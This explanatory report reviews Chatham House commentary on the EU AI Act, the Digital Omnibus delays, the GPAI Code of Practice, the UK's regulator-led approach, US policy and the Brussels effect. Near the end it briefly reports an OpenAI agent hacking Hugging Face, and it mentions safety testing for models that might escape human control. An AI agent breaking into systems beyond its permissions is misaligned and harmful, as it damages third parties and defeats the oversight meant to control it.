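# Chatham House on the EU AI Act, the UK's approach to AI regulation and international coordination

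## Chatham House and the three approaches it compares

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute in London. It was founded in 1920, according to EuroMeSCo's *Chatham House* profile. Since 2023 its staff and fellows have written about how the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States govern artificial intelligence, and whether countries with different rules can work together. The EU passed one general law, the AI Act. The UK left AI regulation to its existing regulators. The US has governed AI mostly through presidential orders, which changed with the president.

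Chatham House's writing on AI comes mainly from its Digital Society, International Law and UK in the World programmes. The online directory Altiorem lists the first two as thematic programmes and the third as regional. Chatham House's *Our editorial standards* page states that the institute "does not take institutional positions on policy issues" and that responsibility for opinions rests with the authors, so they can disagree with one another about the AI Act. Its *Our mission and values* page has the same rule for outside contributors.

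Every Chatham House research paper is fact-checked and read by reviewers inside and outside the institute before publication. An expert comment is a quick reaction to breaking news. It is edited, but the institute's standards do not guarantee peer review. A comment published the week a law passes is one informed person's forecast, so it is fair to check it against later events but not to expect the evidence of a research paper.

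### The EU: one law, sorted by risk

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main idea is that the rules for an AI system should depend on what people use it for, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk.

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
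- **High risk:** This level covers uses that can seriously affect someone's safety or rights, such as exam scoring, credit scoring, visa processing and the sorting of job applications. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, build in activity logs and human oversight, document how the system works, and make it accurate and secure.
- **Transparency risk:** People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and publishers must label deepfakes.
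- **Minimal risk:** Spam filters and video games get no new rules. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use here.

That scheme suits a product with one purpose. The model behind a chatbot can draft a contract or write code, so the Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". The rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to European Commission guidance.

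Systemic risk has a numerical trigger. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Engineers often estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. Compute is only a stand-in for capability. A provider can contest the presumption, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line, and it can move the line as algorithms and hardware improve.

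*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out extra duties for providers of models above that threshold. They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also protect the model and its hardware against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the GPAI rules. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. The AI Office has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

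In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) still gave a timetable ending with "a full roll-out by 2 August 2027". A month later it proposed changing that timetable as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) linked the proposal to two delays: governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

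| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
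| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also changed some of the rules themselves. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. AI in machinery moves largely to the separate law on machines. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole oversight of most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying GPAI model. The Omnibus was therefore only partly a retreat, since the EU postponed and trimmed its rules for particular uses but kept its timetable for the most powerful models.

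### The UK: five principles and the existing regulators

The UK set its course in March 2023 with a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government proposed no general AI law and no new AI regulator. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

1. safety, security and robustness;
2. appropriate transparency and explainability;
3. fairness;
4. accountability and governance;
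5. contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Under this sector-led approach, the Financial Conduct Authority would decide what fairness means for a lending tool, and the medicines regulator would decide what safety means for software that reads scans. The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers expected to introduce a duty for regulators to have due regard to the principles later, if this proved necessary. They also planned a central team to watch for risks in the gaps between regulators' remits.

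The argument for this design is that a regulator that already knows an industry can act sooner than a parliament can legislate, and can revise its guidance when the technology changes. The design is weakest for general-purpose models, because regulators can only use the powers they have, and no single UK regulator is responsible for a model that banks, hospitals and schools all use. The white paper acknowledged this problem with large language models. Governments have since promised an AI bill but not delivered one, so the UK still regulates most AI according to the 2023 design.

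### The US: presidential orders and state laws

The main US federal measure of that period was an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The order also gave federal agencies many tasks, including writing guidance on discrimination and standards for testing. Congress had not written any of this into law, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

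Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead prioritised faster innovation, more data centres and power, and exports of American AI to allies. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend some federal money. An executive order in December 2025 went further by instructing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, telling the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. The order could not itself overturn a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

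States were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, produced a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Companies operating in the US therefore face AI rules from a growing number of states, while the White House opposes most such rules.

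### The Brussels effect

If the EU has a detailed law and the other two do not, the EU's rules might become everyone's by default. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several. In the de jure form, other governments copy EU rules into their own law, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

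Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto form:

- **Market size:** the EU must be too valuable a market for companies to abandon.
- **Regulatory capacity:** it needs the expertise and the sanctions to enforce what it passes.
- **Stringent standards:** its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise complying with them would not satisfy other countries.
- **Inelastic targets:** the rules must attach to something that cannot easily leave. A bank can move capital out of Europe to avoid a rule, but a company cannot move European consumers.
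- **Non-divisibility:** it must be impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to make one version for Europe and another for everywhere else.

The Omnibus bears on the second condition, capacity, because missing standards and unnamed authorities reflect a lack of it. Non-divisibility is probably the hardest condition to judge for software, because a company can quickly switch off a feature for European users, but retraining a large model for each market would be expensive.

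### One hiring tool in three cities

Suppose a firm sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Employers in Paris, London and New York all buy the same version.

In Paris the tool is high-risk, even if a human recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Employment* examples class a ranking tool as high-risk when its scores are a main input to the decision, even if recruiters can override it. If the firm had sold software that only organised CVs into a searchable database, the software would have been exempt. The seller must meet the full list of high-risk duties before putting the tool on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the employer's duties. The employer must assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers'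 representatives, affected staff and applicants that it is using the tool. An applicant whom the decision seriously affects can also ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role in it, according to the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* guidance.

These high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, but a system already on the market before then has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the firm first sells its tool in the EU on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that design to private employers without meeting the rules, but if it waits one more day, it must comply from the start. A vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months would probably lose the exemption soon. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Even while the tool is exempt, the Paris employer has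 to obey data protection and discrimination law.

In London no AI statute covers the tool, and nobody has to audit or register it. The Equality Act 2010 already forbids discrimination in recruitment, whether a person or a program does the sorting, and data protection law governs what the employer does with the CVs. The five principles shape how regulators apply those laws but create no separate duty for the seller. But under draft Commission guidelines, a UK or US company that uses such a tool to assess candidates based in the EU may be directly subject to the AI Act, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI* explains.

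New York City has a rule specifically for this kind of product. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. An employer may use the tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. *Local Law 144 of 2021* also requires employers to give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, including the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Candidates may request another selection process, but the law doesn't guarantee them one. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) guidance says the ban on unaudited use applies to employers and employment agencies, so it affects sellers mainly when customers want an audit before they buy.

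New York City defines a tool's output broadly. In AGORA's text of the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, it includes tagging a CV by its keywords as well as ranking candidates, although the law applies only where the output replaces or substantially assists human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

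In December 2026, New York is the only one of the three cities with AI rules for CV-ranking tools in force, and those rules are local rather than national. That will change when the EU's high-risk duties begin, and the firm will then have to decide how many versions to sell. It can easily limit New York's audit and notices to that city because they are added to a finished product. The EU's requirements on training data, logging and human oversight affect how the product is designed. If a Brussels effect appears in hiring software, those are the parts of the European version most likely to appear in London and New York.

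## Two comments on the EU's influence abroad: the AI Act in 2024 and the Code of Practice in 2025

Chatham House's contributors disagreed about the Brussels effect before the EU had an AI law. Raines (2019), in *Raise the Bar by Leveraging the EU's Regulatory Power*, called the EU a regulatory superpower and urged it to design rules with the rest of the world in mind. He argued that the EU could use the pull of its market, which he put at $20 trillion, without negotiating with anyone, and he saw this as valuable when international cooperation was under strain. He already included AI among the areas for such rules, because the European Commission had convened an expert group on AI ethics. He conceded that the EU could overreach, stifling young industries or giving other countries an advantage.

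Eight months later, Chatham House's *The EU Cannot Build a Foreign Policy on Regulatory Power Alone* (2020) argued that EU rules spread abroad but give the EU little power. It contrasts them with the dollar. Banks everywhere depend on dollar funding, so Washington can cut off a particular company or country, and President Trump could in effect force European companies to join his sanctions on Iran. The EU cannot target anyone in this way with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2016 privacy law. Dozens of countries were adopting versions of the GDPR, but the comment describes the EU's role in this as supplying "useful plumbing". It is even more pessimistic about AI, where it says EU rules would constrain technology that others had mostly developed, while China sold surveillance equipment to governments whose support it wanted.

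The two pieces are compatible on the facts. Raines mainly wanted higher standards for privacy, labour and the environment, and he could get them even if the EU gained no leverage over anyone. Both pieces assume that EU rules spread, which is the part in doubt for AI.

### The AI Act as a second GDPR

The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and Chatham House's *The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) appeared the same day. It gives four ways the law might matter abroad.

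The GDPR is the precedent for the most direct kind of influence. Within two years of that law, Meta and Microsoft had updated their services, and platforms gradually applied their new privacy practices worldwide. The comment leaves open how much privacy improved, since internet users mostly experienced the law as a wave of consent pop-ups, but it does not question the law's global reach. If AI companies did the same, people in Lagos or Chicago would get products built to EU rules without their governments doing anything.

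The comment emphasizes even more the attention that the law would draw to AI. By marking some uses as dangerous, the EU would lead citizens and governments elsewhere to look harder at AI in surveillance, health, education and policing. This is plausible but difficult to test, because the effect of the law is hard to separate from the effect of the technology. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had already alarmed people and pushed the EU itself to add rules for general-purpose models.

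The comment also presents the AI Office, along with the UK's AI Safety Institute, as a new kind of institution that other governments might imitate. The Office planned to hire highly skilled technical staff at high salaries. According to the comment, its influence would come more from this example and from contact between such bodies than from its enforcement powers. Early estimates put its budget at less than half of the £100 million committed to the UK institute.

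Finally, the Act could show that AI businesses can thrive in a regulated market. Lawmakers had changed the text repeatedly to address the concerns of France, Germany and Italy, and had added "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. If businesses do thrive, that would weaken the argument that a country loses its AI industry by regulating it. There is little evidence so far. MLex reported in 2026 that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had found that the GDPR, not the AI Act, was the main regulatory barrier in the period they studied. But the Act's high-risk duties have not begun, so nobody can yet show that businesses thrive under them.

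The comment also names two obstacles. China was writing its own AI rules and building its standards into exports such as autonomous vehicles and digital tutors. The UK and the US had put growth and innovation at the centre of their AI strategies, and other countries might also be reluctant to alienate the industry.

### How the Code of Practice works

The Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models but does not list every test companies should run. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts wrote it with more than 1,400 stakeholders from industry, academia, civil society and rightsholders, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

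The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for companies to document their models. The copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the requirement for a copyright policy. Only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk need the safety and security chapter.

The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, exists to help apply the Code consistently. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter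 scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's later list has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, and none of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list. Meta and the Chinese developers could still sign, because the Code has no deadline, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

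### The "playbook" claim

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, published on 6 August 2025, defends the Code against complaints from two directions. Some civil society groups accused the AI Office and the drafters of giving large US companies privileged access. Others praised the openness of the process but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Critics also wanted companies to tell the public more about how their models work, and some thought the draft weakened protections for users' fundamental rights.

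Industry mostly complained that the rules went too far. The heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause. Google agreed to sign but warned that the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said it would "throttle" the development of advanced models there. It is hard to see how American companies could have captured a code that also severely restricts them, although a long negotiation can easily leave both sides unhappy.

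The comment's main claim is that the drafting process produced "a playbook for democratically making decisions about AI". The drafters had to work out how to keep an open consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings to close, and how to handle lobbying by some of the world's most powerful corporations. Any country that consults on AI rules will face the same problems.

The playbook claim is different from the one about the GDPR precedent. In March 2024 the question was whether companies and governments abroad would adopt the EU's rules. The playbook claim would hold even if regulators abroad only learned from how the EU wrote its rules. A government could study the Code closely, run a better consultation as a result, and still end up with much weaker rules or none.

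That makes the playbook claim easier to defend, but also harder to disprove. The comment counts "cautionary tales" among the lessons, so even a failed code would offer some. Good evidence for the claim would be a regulator outside the EU that ran its own process differently because of the Code. The comment, published less than a month after the Code, has no such example.

The comment also returns to the earlier claim that EU rules spread abroad, because most companies signed the code despite their protests. This is weak evidence, since signing shows only that companies try to obey EU law when they sell in the EU, and a Brussels effect requires them to do the same things where EU law does not apply.

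### What companies say about the Act

The best data on companies abroad come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). The researchers chose 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors and had a language model read their public reports, policies and web pages. The model recorded an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could review and add to their entries.

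Only 13% of the companies named a formal framework for governing AI that they follow. Of those, 53% named the AI Act and 12% named the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Hajdari (2026) reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of that non-EU group, the largest share of any country.

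These are percentages of percentages, so it helps to turn them back into companies:

2,972 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 companies outside the EU cite the Act, or roughly 3% of the sample. Around 34 of them are American.

The 47% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the sample is outside the EU. The sample includes 676 companies from Europe excluding the UK, a group that covers the EU and a few neighbours such as Switzerland, so at least 77% of the sample is non-EU. If location made no difference, at least 77% of the companies citing the Act would be non-EU too. On these figures, at least 16% of the EU companies cite the Act, against about 4% of the others. The Foundation itself, as quoted by Hajdari, describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and strongest where companies have the most to gain in the EU market.

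Even those 96 citations don't show that a company changed what it does. Many of these companies sell in the EU, so the Act already binds them. (Hajdari first says that they have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the law covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU.) Graham Greenleaf, in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this legal reach from the other things people call Brussels effects. If an American bank cites the Act because of its Paris branch, that is EU law applying to business in the EU. A de facto Brussels effect would mean that the bank uses the same controls in Ohio, and a citation in an annual report doesn't show whether it does.

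The figures on practice are also low. Of all the companies, 12.4% report a policy for human oversight of AI systems. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights, according to Hajdari. Companies that cite the Act tend to report better board oversight and clearer AI plans, but a company with a large compliance department would probably have those anyway. The figures could also understate the Act's influence, since a company can change its products without publishing anything about it.

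The citations are better evidence for the comment's point about attention. Companies that name an outside standard for AI usually name the EU's, including in the US, where the federal government opposes it.

An opinion article on the same data, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, makes the optimistic case. Global companies could take the strictest rules as their benchmark, because running a separate system of AI governance for each market may be too complex and legally risky. But the article also reports that US companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

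Whether they can do that with AI depends on the product. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that companies can easily split AI applications by market. The GDPR spread through a few huge platforms whose data flows were hard to divide by country, whereas AI applications are more like plug-ins that a carmaker or software company adapts to its own users. The argument is convincing for a medical device with settings for each country, but much less so for the underlying model, since a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe has tested the same model it sells in America.

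A de facto Brussels effect is therefore most likely to come from the Code's safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might indicate the practices that shape expectations of advanced AI developers worldwide. It is difficult to credit the Code with these practices, because several signatories were already testing their models for such risks before it existed.

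### Few governments have copied the Act

It is easier to observe whether governments have copied the EU, and few have. In CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Anda Bologa found that Peru had passed AI laws echoing the EU's. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law, but it already takes many of its market rules from the EU.

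Such counts depend on what one accepts as a copy, as South Korea shows. Its AI Basic Act of December 2024 uses the EU's language of risk and transparency. But developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review without needing an outside audit, and fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU's can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A generous count would also include Colorado. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* reports that US lawyers described the state's AI law as influenced by the EU. Greenleaf gives Chile as another example of emulation. Even so, the total is far below the dozens of countries that were adopting versions of the GDPR by 2020.

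Bologa says this is because the Act is complicated, came before international talks had settled much, and imposes heavy costs on companies before they can sell anything. Many governments also expect more benefit than harm from AI. Crum points out that countries moved towards the GDPR to keep personal data flowing to and from the EU. Governments gain no comparable benefit from copying the AI Act, because exporters have to meet the EU's requirements whether or not their own country has a similar law.

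On this evidence, the warnings about obstacles in Chatham House's 2024 comment were more accurate than its hopes, especially the warning that governments would put growth first. Engler had already argued in 2022, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, that some parts of the law would matter abroad but that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard.

The GDPR comparison is still a little unfair to the Act. The GDPR began to apply two years after the EU adopted it, while companies will have waited more than three and a half years for the Act's high-risk rules, so they have had little reason to rebuild their products yet. Bologa also accepts that one widely reported AI disaster could lead governments to look for a ready-made law.

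Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect is "experimentalist governance", in which several governments face the same problem without knowing the best solution, so each tries something, watches the others, and borrows what seems to work. He thinks the AI Act fits this description because it mostly sets procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later. It also uses two methods of supervision, with national authorities overseeing most high-risk uses and the AI Office overseeing general-purpose models. Another country would struggle to copy the whole law, but could adopt a ban or a testing rule from it. Crum was predicting from the features of the technology and the law, so his argument gives a reason to expect governments to learn from each other but doesn't show that they have.

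Raines's hope of exporting high standards also depends on the exported rules being good. Almada and Radu (2024) doubt this for AI in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, because the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods from product safety law, which they consider too limited for the job. Countries that copied the Act would also adopt this weakness.

### The AI Office since August 2025

Chatham House's 2025 comment ends by proposing that the AI Office work with the drafters of the Code of Practice on a public report about what went well and badly, help regulators elsewhere use the lessons, and share its findings with the OECD and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The comment also anticipates later versions of the Code.

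The EU itself has reused the format for a second voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content. The first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. The second code suggests that officials in Brussels consider the method worth repeating, but the playbook claim was about regulators elsewhere.

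What they can learn will depend partly on whether the Code survives enforcement. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, demand information and access to a model, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Its preferred first step is still "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, with formal powers kept for cases where talking is not enough. But on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

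The Office has a lot to check and few people to do it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Some breaches, such as a missing summary of training data, take no technical skill to find. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

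In July, just before the EU gained new powers to enforce the AI Act, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, described Europe's response as "silence" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, while a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the Act's first enforcement test. OpenAI has signed the Code, including its chapter on safety and security, so the case will also show how much signing matters when something goes wrong.

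## What Chatham House authors say about the UK's approach

In January 2023, two months before the UK government published its white paper, Kate Jones made a case against the policy in it. Jones, a specialist in human rights law, was then an associate fellow of Chatham House's International Law Programme. In *AI governance and human rights* (Jones, 2023), she argued that human rights law should be the baseline for governing AI. She thought that the UK and the US, unlike the EU, had largely overlooked it. She was responding to a July 2022 outline of UK policy and a draft of the AI Act, both of which changed after she wrote.

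### Human rights as the baseline

By 2022 one inventory listed more than 165 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which used words such as "fairness" in different ways. A company could choose the version that suited it, and people treated unfairly by an algorithm could not enforce any of them in court. Jones argues that human rights law avoids these problems. Every state has joined at least some of the human rights treaties, and courts and governments have spent more than 70 years working out what they mean. Starting from the treaties would also spare governments from having to negotiate new values, which she expected geopolitics to block.

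Human rights law has a method for cases where interests conflict. A court first asks whether a measure interferes with a right. If it does, the court asks whether the measure is lawful, and then whether it is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim.

Jones's British example is a case that the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. South Wales Police was trying out live facial recognition at public events. The system compared each face with a watch list and deleted it immediately if there was no match. A man whose face the cameras had captured brought the first challenge to AI under UK human rights law. The court found that the police had no proper legal basis for using the system, but it declined to find that they had struck the wrong balance between his rights and the community's interests. It also found that they should have checked the software for racial and gender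 bias, although there was no evidence of any. The force later brought the technology back for certain uses. The court imposed conditions on facial recognition without banning it, which fits Jones's view that human rights law need not prevent innovation.

She also wants better remedies. People need to know who is responsible for an AI system, how it reached a decision about them and how to complain. Individual complaints work better for serious harm to a few people than for smaller harms to many, so she wants groups to be able to challenge a whole system.

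The police case shows that British judges were applying human rights law to AI more than two years before Jones's paper appeared, so her criticism of the UK fits policymakers better than courts. She cites a review of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which 23 mentioned human rights and only five used them as a framework. (Jones says these five are about 15% of those that mention human rights, but they are 22% of the 23 and 14% of all 36.) The review covered documents from around the world, so it can't show that the UK was worse than other countries.

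Jones specifically criticises the UK's July 2022 plan, which proposed no new law and left regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. Ministers feared that general regulation would stifle innovation. Jones replies that responsible companies would rather have clear rules that also bind their competitors, and that sector rules can miss risks that cross sectors, such as AI in workplaces. Governments also have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, so in her view they cannot wait and see how AI develops. She recommends only that governments "consider cross-cutting regulation", which is surprisingly mild given these arguments.

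Human rights treaties bind states, while companies have only a responsibility to respect human rights under UN principles that are not legally binding. So a government that wants to protect job applicants from a biased hiring tool must still pass a law or give a regulator the power to act. Human rights law sets the goal but leaves open whether to pursue it through one AI law or a dozen regulators. The UK's sector-led approach could in principle satisfy Jones if the regulators had enough power and staff.

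Jones accepts that human rights are not enough on their own. Her paper came out only six weeks after ChatGPT and has little on general-purpose models. Tests of necessity and proportionality are also less useful for a model that could assist a bioweapons attack but has not yet harmed anyone.

### How far the EU was an exception

Jones credits the EU with putting human rights at the core of the draft AI Act. The draft would have banned subliminal manipulation that could cause physical or psychological harm, along with most police use of biometric identification in public spaces. She also points out that the rules for high-risk systems might not cover a billboard that reads the emotions of passers-by without identifying them.

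The final Act went further than the draft in some ways. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority. But in *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter on the final law, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue that the Act leaves crucial decisions to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. Yeung is not hostile to Jones's approach. She had earlier argued for AI governance centred on human rights, in work that Jones cites. Almada and Radu have similar doubts about protecting rights through product safety law.

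EU membership did not guarantee good practice before the Act either. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms the Dutch government was using, and Jones reports that six failed its requirements on matters such as privacy and bias.

Jones's contrast therefore holds for the text of the EU's law, but much less clearly for how well people are protected. Until the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems take effect, a job applicant in Paris relies on much the same kinds of law as one in London.

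The white paper's five principles included redress but not human rights as such. Jones's argument has found support in Parliament, where the Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to risk, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In its reply of 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators, roughly the position Jones criticised almost four years earlier.

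### Bletchley and Britain as a problem-solver

Chatham House's other main work on the UK in 2023 was about Britain's influence abroad. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited governments and companies to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, which would focus on "frontier" risks, meaning those from the most advanced models. O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, asked whether Britain could write the AI rulebook and urged it to take on a "problem-solving role" in the global effort. The problems she had in mind were people using powerful models to design bioweapons, and models acting in ways humans could not control or understand.

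Olivia O'Sullivan, who directs the institute's UK in the World programme, chaired a members' event at Chatham House a week before the summit. She described the US as the leader in innovation, China as an industrial power and the EU as the world's largest regulator. The UK fitted none of these descriptions. Unlike the EU, it could not rely on the size of its market to get others to adopt its rules, but it could bring rivals together and pay for technical work that every government needed. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that neither the summit nor the UK's new AI Safety Institute would deliver an international regulatory framework, but said that both could be important first steps.

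Speakers at the members' event had several doubts:

- **The agenda:** Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the summit's focus too narrow. Algorithms already affected people's lives, and UK regulators probably lacked the capacity to deal with them. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, gave the example of a 14-year-old whose school thought ChatGPT had written his essay. He had to prove that it hadn't.
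- **The guests:** Kleinman feared "a cosy room full of US Big Tech mates" if China stayed away. Bennett wanted a voice for countries such as Nigeria, where the harms and benefits might look very different. An audience member asked whether companies had promoted the idea of frontier risk to shape the law in their own interest.
- **The pace:** Jean Innes, who ran the Alan Turing Institute, said that governments used to regulate and then review the result after three to five years, which was now too slow.

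Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, defended the focus on frontier risks but wanted more than a summit. He proposed that governments register the largest models, track the computing power used to train them and withdraw the licences of any that proved unsafe. He also supported a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and warned against leaving control of AI to one country, since a change of government there could put everyone at risk.

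The summit resolved some of these doubts. China attended, and 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. Governments commissioned Bengio to lead an international scientific report, which was first published in full in January 2025. They did not create a regulator. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that South Korea's science minister called on the first day for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, so the form of cooperation was still unsettled. The UK also did not adopt Bengio's licensing scheme. Bennett's complaint has proved the most accurate, because British work on frontier models has since advanced much faster than the law on everyday algorithms.

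### The AI Security Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) days before the summit. It tests advanced models, often before their release, to find out whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or escape human control. It also does research and shares findings with other governments. The US, Japan, Singapore and others founded similar bodies, and their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The "problem-solving role" worked in this case because the UK had built, without needing a law, something useful that other countries wanted to copy.

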